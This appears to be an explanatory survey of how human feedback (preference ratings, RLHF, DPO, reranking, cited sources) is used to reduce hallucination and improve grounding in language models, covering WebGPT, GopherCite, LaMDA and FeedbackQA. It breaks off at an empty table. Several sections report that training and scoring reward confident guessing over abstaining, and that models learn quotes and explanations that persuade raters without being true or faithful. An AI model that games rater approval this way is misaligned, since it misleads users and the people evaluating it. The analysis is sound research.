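# Using human feedback to reduce hallucination and improve grounding and explanation in language models

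## Hallucination, grounding, explanation and the ways feedback reaches a model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers first fit to a huge body of text (pretraining) and then adjust so that the model answers questions and follows instructions (post-training). The text it produces is fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the source it was given. Human feedback is any judgement or correction from a person that developers use to change the model's later answers. It is one obvious remedy for hallucinations because people can often recognise them.

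In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot when the lighthouse in the town of Port Ellery opened. The chatbot answers, "The Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1887, after the steamer Corinna sank off the harbour." The steamer did sink, but the lighthouse opened in 1878, according to the harbour board's log. A reader can't tell from the wording which half of the answer is true.

### Factuality, grounding and explanation

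Factuality means that an answer is true, so the chatbot's answer of 1887 is not factual. Grounding means that an identified source, such as a document, an image or a stored fact, supports the answer. An answer can have either property without the other. If the chatbot relied on a tourist leaflet that misprinted 1878 as 1887, its answer of "1887" is grounded but false. If the leaflet gives no year and the chatbot answers "1878" from pretraining, its answer is true but not grounded in the leaflet.

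The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that the source doesn't confirm but that may well be accurate. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for plausible falsehoods, so the true but unsupported "1878" would count as a hallucination in some studies and as a correct answer in others. Hallucination rates from two studies are comparable only if both counted the same thing.

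An explanation is text or structure that gives reasons why an answer is right or wrong, or describes how the model reached it. It is faithful if it identifies what actually determined the model's answer. Suppose the chatbot adds, "Harbour records date the first lamp to 1887, when insurers demanded a light." This explanation is convincing, but it is unfaithful if the chatbot had no harbour records and took the year from the leaflet. "The second paragraph of the leaflet has 1887" would be faithful, and more useful because the reader could check the leaflet, but the year would still be wrong.

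A reader can judge whether an explanation is convincing by reading it, but checking whether it is faithful takes an experiment, such as removing the leaflet and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Forms of feedback

Feedback comes from raters, whom developers recruit to judge answers, and from users, who judge answers while using a product. Some projects collect gamified feedback, which uses points, rankings or a story to motivate people to give it. The amount of information in a single piece of feedback varies widely, whoever gives it.

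| Form of feedback | Applied to the lighthouse answer | What the developer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | A user presses the button | Whether the year, the shipwreck, the length or the tone was the trouble |
| Preference | A rater picks "I could not find the year" over the original answer | Why, and whether either answer is true |
| Rating with a written reason | "2 out of 5, I think the date is off" | The right date, and how to turn the comment into a training signal |
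| Marked false passage | A rater highlights "1887" | What should stand there instead |
| Full correction | A rater writes "1878" and names the harbour log | Whether the rater is right |

The order is rough, since a written reason sometimes contains the whole correction. The effort required tends to rise in the same direction, from a click that takes a second to a correction that requires somebody to find the log.

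Preference feedback, in which a person chooses the best of two or more answers, became the standard form partly because it is cheap to collect in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The raters also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it contained a hallucination. Raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a different rater would have reversed a fair share of the comparisons.

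### What feedback can change

Changing the model's weights is the most far-reaching option, because the new behaviour appears for every user and can carry over to questions that nobody reported. It can also make the model less accurate on facts it had already learned. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 8,000 facts that the models had already learned and 8,000 that they had not. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on a separate set of previously learned facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. There was no such fall when the training set contained only previously learned facts.

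Invented names that resembled real place names damaged the model's knowledge of real places, while random identifiers did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. A penalty for drifting away from an earlier snapshot of the model cut the loss to about 2 points. Correcting one fact about a lighthouse is a much smaller change than adding 8,000 facts, but a developer who feeds in thousands of user corrections has reason to re-test questions the model previously answered correctly.

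Feedback can also change the ranking of candidate answers. The system generates, say, sixteen answers to the lighthouse question, and a scorer trained on human judgements picks one to show. The model that generates the answers doesn't change. This method works only if at least one of the sixteen gives the correct answer, 1878.

A third possibility is a store of facts that the model consults before it answers. If someone adds the line "Port Ellery lighthouse, opened 1878", the change takes effect at once, and anyone can inspect or delete it later. But storing a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will find it and use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted both and one fact that ruled one of them out. Many wrong choices came from models that answered the relevant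 factual questions correctly when asked them in isolation. Web search was switched off, so those facts came from the models' weights, but a model could ignore a stored correction in much the same way.

Finally, developers can add a reported error to the test set they use to judge the next model. The lighthouse question, with 1878 as its answer, then affects which later version they release, but it doesn't change the present chatbot. Its influence grows when they tune each version against the test.

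### Fine-tuning, reward models, RLHF and DPO

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Given the question and the corrected sentence, it adjusts the model's weights to make the corrected words more probable. This method suits full corrections but not preferences, because the better of two answers may still be bad, and training the model to imitate it ignores how it compared with the other answer.

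Developers therefore often train a reward model, a model that predicts from human judgements the score a person would give an answer. Its usual basis is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows for two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

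The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Let A be the confident lighthouse answer with a score of 2.0, and B the reply "I could not find the year" with a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that roughly four raters in five will choose A. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and about 1.70 if the rater picked B, and a surprising choice moves the scores much more than an expected one. The formula does not use the harbour log, so if raters prefer the false answer, its score goes up.

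Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on example answers written by raters, then trained a reward model on raters' rankings of answers. Finally, the model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores. This last step used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels, so a limited number of judgements could steer a great deal of training, which is much of RLHF's appeal.

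That last step maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce high-scoring answers unlike any the raters saw, or to give only a few high-scoring replies.

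Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used the known result that the best possible model under the RLHF objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and starting probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels because the preference formula uses only differences between rewards for the same question. The developer can then put the remaining expression into the preference formula and train the language model on pairs as if it were the reward model.

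If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred lighthouse answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14. This corresponds to a predicted preference of 53% for the preferred answer. Further training pushes the two apart, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Basic DPO treats each answer as a whole, so if the preferred answer has the right year and a friendlier tone, training reinforces both. This is why RLHF-V gives extra weight to the passages that people corrected.

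### Why training can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues expect a model to fail on facts such as the date of an obscure lighthouse. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but these dates follow none, so a model that has seen one only once or never has little basis for answering correctly. Their analysis ties the error rate after pretraining to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to a model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text. Hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

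Post-training could teach the chatbot to say "I don't know", but the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess at the year with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing never does worse on average, however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

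With a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, the 20% guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so "I don't know", which still scores 0, is the better reply. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 instead of 3 for the 75% threshold, which contradicts its own formula.) The proposal is to state the penalty in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it, and to do this in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence alongside dozens of accuracy scores.

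OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of them, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate. But if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions, the newer one scores −4, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

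*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) later made this argument in *Nature* and reported an experiment in which four frontier models answered each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36% correct, while its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. In a further run, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when told that abstaining would earn nothing. Its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its accuracy rose by about six points.

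This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about how much they contribute to hallucination in deployed products. It also comes from benchmarks, so extending it to human feedback is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A rater who cannot check the year and finds "1887" more helpful than "I could not find the year" rewards guessing, as a right-or-wrong test does, and may reward a wrong answer, as a test with a faulty answer key would. Preference training can also help, and Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They add that web search reduces errors but does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

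### Measuring improvement

Because raters can be persuaded by false answers, any claim that feedback made a system more truthful needs a measurement independent of the people whose approval the training optimized. If raters preferred the confident lighthouse answer, and the trained model then produces more such answers, the same raters will report that it has improved, even if those answers are false.

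An evaluation can be more or less independent of the feedback used in training. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data. This guards against a model fitted to the tastes of about forty contractors, but a wrong date that looks plausible to one group will probably look plausible to the other. Using an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person, doesn't solve this problem by itself, because such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Stronger measures use evidence that didn't come from the raters. Factuality can be tested with questions that have established answers, or by a checker who has the source, such as the harbour log, and time to read it. Grounding can be tested by comparing each claim with the passage cited for it.

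Explanations need their own measure. If raters score the story about harbour records and insurers more highly after training, that shows only that the story has become more persuasive. Evidence of a better explanation would be that readers who see it catch the wrong year more often, or that harbour records had some part in producing the answer.

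## WebGPT and GopherCite, trained on ratings of answers with sources

A rater who can't check a fact, such as when a lighthouse opened, can only judge how believable the answer sounds. Two early projects tried to solve this by making the model quote its evidence, so that the rater could compare each claim with a passage. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, used a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), from Google's sister company DeepMind, used a system called GopherCite.

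When answers come with sources, raters judge whether a passage supports a claim, which is easier than judging whether the claim is true. Their ratings therefore measure grounding, and any gain in factuality has to come indirectly, through the quality of the sources.

### How WebGPT finds and quotes a source

GPT-3 reads and writes only text, so OpenAI built a text version of a web browser for it. At each step the model receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier actions, and it replies with one command. It can search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or go back. Asked about Port Ellery, it might search for the lighthouse, open the harbour board's page, find the word "opened" and issue a quote command containing the sentence to be saved. If the sentence is on the page, the software stores it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing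 ends when the model issues an end command or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotes. The model then receives the question and the stored quotes, and writes an answer of about a paragraph with numbered references.

A pretrained model hasn't been trained to use these commands. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate contractors who had answered about 6,200 questions with the same browser. More than 90% of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations.

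Models at various stages of training then produced pairs of answers for raters to compare. In the full procedure, a rater read the first answer and its quotes, rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well the evidence supported each claim. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater decided which was more useful overall, giving most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, but each comparison still took about ten minutes. They made roughly 21,500 comparisons, which took about 3,600 hours in total.

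Training used very little of this detail. The reward model learned only from the final verdict, with "much better" merged into "better". OpenAI also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other marks, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. Raters agreed 73% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT raters did. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make judgements more consistent, which is plausible, but they did not have raters compare the same answers without references.

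### Choosing the best of several answers

OpenAI used the reward model for reinforcement learning, starting from the model that imitated the contractors, and for best-of-n sampling, also known as rejection sampling or reranking. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers to the same question and shows only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that n is 4 and the question is when the lighthouse opened:

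| Sampled answer | Quoted evidence | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Tourist leaflet: "The lighthouse opened in 1887" | 1.6 |
| 1878 | Harbour board: "The lighthouse opened in 1878" | 2.1 |
| 1878 | An article about the wreck of the *Corinna* | −0.4 |
| In the nineteenth century | Harbour board: "The lighthouse opened in 1878" | 0.7 |

The system shows the second answer. The third has the right year but scores badly because its quote has nothing to do with the lighthouse. The top two scores differ by 0.5, so by the preference formula given earlier, the reward model predicts that about 62% of raters would prefer the harbour board's answer to the leaflet's. If the harbour board's page were confusingly written and that answer scored only 1.4, the system would show the leaflet's answer, 1887.

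More samples give the system more chances to produce a good answer. If each one had an independent 30% chance of being good, a set of four would contain at least one good answer 76% of the time, and a set of sixteen would almost always contain one. But the reward model still has to score a good answer highest, and a larger set is more likely to contain a bad answer that it scores too highly. Larger sets also take more computation, since the system has to write n answers to every question.

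In WebGPT, a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and raters preferred that answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning to one from the imitation model only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and that the reward model can then choose among the answers after the searches are finished. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied and can more easily exploit the reward model's mistakes. The main version of WebGPT therefore used imitation and best-of-64 sampling, without reinforcement learning.

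### What improved in WebGPT

Raters compared WebGPT's answers to new ELI5 questions with answers that contractors had written using the same browser. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that training on human comparisons was essential, because they would not expect a model that only imitated the contractors to exceed 50%. But the raters followed the same procedure as in training, so the result measures approval by the same standards that WebGPT was trained to satisfy.

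For a second test, OpenAI compared WebGPT with the highest-voted Reddit answers. It removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters, whose short instructions asked them, among other things, to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. They were more independent, but the comparison answers were weaker, because many Reddit questions get only a few low-effort replies.

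The other two tests used established answers. TruthfulQA is a set of questions written so that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. ("I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.) WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures, but worse than people. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 58.7% correctly by itself and 69.5% when also given WebGPT's output.

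These are real gains in factuality, but it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed. The version of WebGPT in the TriviaQA test was trained only to imitate contractors and did not use the reward model. On TruthfulQA, the full system was compared with a GPT-3 that had no web access, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of having sources. OpenAI did not directly measure hallucinations on ELI5, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

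### GopherCite

GopherCite does less searching than WebGPT. It sends the user's question unchanged to Google and gives the text of one result at a time to Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. For each result, Gopher writes a short claim, the title of the page and a supporting quote. While it writes the quote, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so Gopher can't invent a quote. A reward model then chooses among the answers.

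The model writes the claim before it selects the quote. It has the page as input throughout, but the passage it quotes may not be what led it to the claim. Menick and colleagues describe such quotes as a type of explanation and state that their method does nothing to ensure the explanation is faithful.

GopherCite's raters saw two answers, each with its claim in one box and the page title and quote in another. They could not see the page's address, and the instructions told them not to use outside sources. They marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were supposed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. They then chose the better answer. They had to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported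 to one that wasn't, and otherwise could favour shorter evidence or more natural English. DeepMind screened raters by comparing their choices with the researchers' own and required 85% agreement, which only 24 of the first 100 candidates reached.

DeepMind prompted Gopher to generate tens of thousands of example answers instead of paying people to write them, then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. It also trained a smaller reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and taught it to predict those two marks. The raters and the reward model received the quote without the rest of the page, so neither could detect whether the next sentence contradicted the claim. DeepMind used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, then sent new answers to raters and repeated the process several times.

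The main evaluation measured the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. It used 115 fact-seeking questions from a dataset called Natural Questions and 121 questions from ELI5:

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
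| With reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |
| Answer and passage chosen by people | 83.5% | not available |

The margins of error are between 6 and 8 points, so the ordering of the best systems is uncertain, but the gain from choosing among many answers is clear. That gain is also unlikely to reflect only the tastes of particular raters. The Natural Questions ratings came from the pool that had supplied the training data, but DeepMind recruited new people for ELI5, and they also rated the selected answers much higher.

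If half of all single answers are good, 64 independent attempts should nearly always include a good one, yet only 80% of the answers GopherCite selected were good. Either the model fails repeatedly on the same questions or the reward model picks the wrong answer. The raters were also strict, rejecting about one in six of the answers and passages that people had chosen.

Raters preferred GopherCite to the human-chosen Natural Questions answers 49.5% of the time and to Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. The Reddit figure is lower than WebGPT's 69%, but DeepMind used only Reddit answers that included a link, which tend to be better than average, and it left the references in.

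### Declining to answer

DeepMind trained GopherCite to answer every question, but the system can abstain by replying "I don't know" when the reward score of its best answer falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system attempts, and should improve the remaining answers. When GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. Using the reward score to decide which questions to decline worked better than using the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer.

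Whether the system should decline some questions depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose the improved figures are exactly 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. For every 100 Natural Questions, answering all of them gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, while answering only 70 gives 63 good and 7 bad. Declining therefore loses 17 good answers and avoids 13 bad ones. If a good answer earns one point and a bad one loses one point, answering everything scores 60 and declining scores 56. If a bad answer loses three points, the scores are 20 and 42. On ELI5, declining loses 11 good answers and avoids 19 bad ones, so it scores higher even with a one-point penalty. A developer can choose a different threshold for each use without retraining the model.

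### Groundedness in LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues at Google, 2022) used corrections as well as ratings to improve grounding in a conversational model. Contractors checked the model's factual claims with a search tool and rewrote its replies to match what they found, adding links where they had used web pages. The model learned to imitate them by drafting a reply, sending search queries and revising the draft. In one conversation, its draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. After searching, the model replaced this with a sourced remark about her flower arranging. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, groundedness was the percentage whose claims authoritative sources could support. Raters judged 784 replies, and LaMDA scored 73.2%, better than before this training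 but well below people who had the search tool. Google also reported a "citation accuracy" of 65%, which measures how often the model gave a link when one was needed, not whether the linked page supported the claim.

### Supported but false, or chosen to persuade

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show that many answers rated as supported were not marked as true. Raters marked 59.3% of its answers as plausible and supported when they saw them with their quotes, but only 22.4% as true when they saw the claims without the quotes, alongside the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers. Gopher without the citation training had 31.0% of its answers marked as true, although it gave informative answers less often. The share of answers that were both true and informative was similar, at 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite.

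When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, with a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have helped. But Menick and colleagues also point out that a model that must quote a source has no evidence for the true answer if no page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

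WebGPT scored much higher on the same dataset, at 75%. Nakano and colleagues attribute its truthfulness to Bing's filtering of results and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite's raters could not see a page's address, and their instructions for Wikipedia passages were to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. This may explain part of the difference, though the two systems and their tests differed in many other ways. WebGPT made similar mistakes. In answer to one question, it relied on an unreliable source and affirmed that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

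An accurate quotation can still mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of a convincing study that several others failed to replicate. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages this, because it rewards the model for passages that raters find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. In an experiment on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that took the belief for granted seemed to produce more inaccurate answers than neutral or sceptical ones, although there were too few questions to be sure. Citations also make WebGPT's mistakes look more authoritative, which is more worrying because users tend to prefer answers with more citations.

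Both teams suggest debate as a possible remedy, with one model looking for evidence against another's claims. That could expose a selective quote. Debate alone would not solve every problem with quoting, because some true claims have no short passage to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", which someone would have to check by counting.

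### Citations in current assistants

Search-based assistants now routinely attach links to their answers, and recent studies of whether the linked pages support the claims have found widely varying results. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for three search engines that write answers, including You.com and Perplexity. Gemini's deep research mode, which searches the web and writes a long report, scored 40.3%.

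Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on Perplexity users' requests, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tasks and scoring methods differ, so these percentages don't show whether citations have improved over time.

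Checking that a link works and leads to a relevant page often won't reveal whether a citation is accurate. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), reports from 14 models consistently linked to working pages on the right topic, but every provider scored lower on factual accuracy than on link accessibility or relevance. More searching made factual accuracy worse, while the links remained just as relevant and accessible.

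A claim can also have support in a source that the answer doesn't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that most grounded claims had support in a cited page, while some had support only in pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite. Claims with no support in either set of pages were less factual than the rest.

Factuality and grounding can move in opposite directions. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to Search Engine Land, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But The Decoder reports that among correct answers, the share not fully supported by the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

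LLM judges made these assessments, and Oumi's own product checked support, though Oumi adjusted its estimates for the judges' hand-checked accuracy rate. Google told reporters that the study "has serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*. "Not fully supported" is also a demanding standard for a summary of several sentences. An overview could give the right year for the lighthouse and link to the harbour log, but still fail because the log doesn't mention the steamer.

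## FeedbackQA, where people rated answers and said why

WebGPT's raters recorded detailed judgements of sources and claims, but its reward model was trained only on their final choice. In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate answers and explain their ratings in writing, then tested whether this feedback could improve a system that was already running. Their dataset, FeedbackQA, contains 9,434 pieces of feedback on answers to questions about Covid-19. They used it to choose better answers and to generate explanations that might help readers judge an answer.

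FeedbackQA uses a retrieval system, which answers a question by picking a passage from a fixed collection instead of writing an answer. The collection held 2,951 passages from the websites of the World Health Organization (WHO) and of public authorities in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. The system can't invent a travel rule because every answer is a passage that one of these bodies published. Its typical mistake is to return an irrelevant passage. In one case, it answered a question about a visa for the pandemic with a passage on how to apply for a visa to work in a critical sector.

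FeedbackQA therefore provides only indirect evidence about hallucination. It is more relevant to grounding, because a language model that answers from retrieved documents needs the right ones.

### Collecting the ratings and reasons

Li and colleagues took questions and answers from the official sites' FAQ pages and paid crowdworkers to write questions for other passages. This gave them 27,722 questions, each paired with a passage that answered it. They used these pairs to train a separate retriever for each of the five sources. A retriever scores how well each passage matches the question, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, using the preference formula given earlier, extended from two options to many. The base retriever used BERT, a small language model that represents text as numbers instead of writing it.

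They then showed crowdworkers a question with the retriever's top two passages. For each passage, a worker chose a rating of "excellent", "good", "could be improved" or "bad" and wrote a few sentences about its strengths or weaknesses. Three workers judged each question-passage pair, at 40 cents per piece of feedback. Li and colleagues collected no feedback for Canada, to test whether the feedback helped with a source it didn't cover.

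Li and colleagues call these people users, but McGill-NLP's *Dataset Card for FeedbackQA* lists the annotators as crowdworkers. They didn't need the answers themselves, because the questions had been prepared in advance. The researchers describe the setup as a simulation and warn that feedback on a real product could be noisy or malicious. Real users would also be much less likely to write a reason every time, though some do so unprompted in chat logs.

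Li and colleagues analysed 100 of the written reasons. Most included a general verdict such as "This directly answers the question". When workers gave high ratings, they mostly identified the useful part of the passage, and when they gave "bad" ratings, they often described what was wrong or missing. One worker marked an answer down for its grammar and an unnecessary "yes", so a middling rating didn't always mean there was a problem with the content.

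### Reranking the passages

Li and colleagues used the feedback to train a second model, a reranker that reordered the passages the retriever had found, rather than retraining the retriever. The reranker, which used the language model BART, took a question and a passage together and predicted the probability of each rating. If two workers chose "excellent" and one chose "good", the training target was two-thirds "excellent" and one-third "good", which preserved their disagreement.

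For a new question, the retriever selects five passages and the system gives each one this score:

score = retriever's probability for the passage + reranker's probability of an "excellent" rating

Li and colleagues also tried the average predicted rating, on a scale from 0 ("bad") to 3 ("excellent"), but the probability of "excellent" worked better.

One of the questions in the study was "What are the restrictions to travelers landing in the US?" A candidate answer was about pilots reporting sick passengers, which shares many keywords with the question but doesn't answer it. With invented scores and four invented alternatives, reranking could work like this:

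| Passage | Retriever | Chance of "excellent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots must report sick passengers | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Who may enter the US | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Giving contact details to an airline | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Tests before departure | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Advice on cruise ships | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The retriever alone would show the passage about pilots, but the reranker moves the entry rules to the top. If the retriever had scored the passage about pilots 0.97 and the entry rules 0.02, the reranker would have had little influence, because reversing the order would take a difference of more than 0.95 in the chance of "excellent". The reranker also can't move up a passage that the retriever ranked sixth.

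Best-of-n sampling in WebGPT and GopherCite works similarly, but its candidates are newly written answers. Because the reranker is a separate model, a developer can keep it when switching to a better retriever. Reranking requires extra computation for every question.

### Accuracy

Li and colleagues measured how often the top passage was the one originally matched to the question. This measure doesn't depend on the approval of the workers who gave the feedback, but it assumes that the official passages are true, and it may count another equally useful passage as an error.

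A reranker could help simply because it adds a second, larger model. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another reranker on the original questions, labelling each correct passage "excellent" and randomly chosen passages "bad". This gave them far more training examples than the feedback did. They also trained a reranker on both datasets. The stronger retriever used BART in place of BERT, and nobody had given feedback on its answers.

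| Reranker trained on | Base retriever | Stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 64.75% | 67.42% |
| Original data | 65.98% | 68.33% |
| Feedback | 66.59% | 69.12% |
| Both | 67.97% | 70.10% |

The feedback reranker raised the base retriever's accuracy by 1.84 points, but a reranker trained only on the original data achieved two-thirds of that gain. The two rerankers differed significantly only with the stronger retriever. A developer already has the original data, so it is more useful to compare training on that data alone with training on both sets. Adding the feedback raised accuracy by about 2 points with either retriever.

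The feedback reranker also improved accuracy on Canadian questions, from 81.49% to 83.74% with the base retriever and from 82.49% to 84.38% with the stronger one. The reranker trained on the original data did slightly worse with both retrievers, even though that data included thousands of Canadian questions. This suggests that the feedback reranker learned something general from the ratings about whether a passage answers a question, at least for official advice about one disease.

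On WHO questions, accuracy fell from 81.19% to 77.05% with the base retriever. It also fell with the other two rerankers, so the feedback was not the only possible cause. The WHO test set was small, with roughly 140 questions, so a 4-point fall is about six questions. With the stronger retriever, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.97% to 82.51%.

The figures for the base retriever may contain an error. Li and colleagues report the same results for it on the test questions as on the validation questions, which they used to compare versions of the system. All five sources and the overall average match to two decimal places, which is very unlikely by chance. If the mistake is in the test results, the gain of 1.84 points and the fall on WHO questions were both measured from the wrong baseline. The stronger retriever's results differ between the two sets, and its accuracy improved on every source,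 so its overall gain of 1.70 points is better evidence.

### Whether the written reasons improved the ranking

The reranker in these tests learned only from the ratings. Li and colleagues also built a version that first generated an explanation and then predicted a rating. On the validation questions, it scored lower than the rating-only version, with 68.68% against 68.91% using the base retriever and 69.86% against 70.70% using the stronger one. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to explain and rate was too hard with so little data.

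The written reasons therefore didn't contribute to the main accuracy results, although they took more effort to give than ratings. Any value they had in this study came from the explanations the model learned to write from them. Those explanations describe whether a passage answers the question, not why the retriever selected it, so they aren't faithful explanations.

### Testing the explanations

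For the explanation test, Li and colleagues took 60 answers that already had feedback and asked new crowdworkers to judge each one as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each answer received two judgements in each of four conditions. Each condition had separate workers, so nobody could carry information from one to another. A judgement counted as accurate if it matched the earlier workers' rating.

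| Text shown with the answer | Accurate judgements | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|
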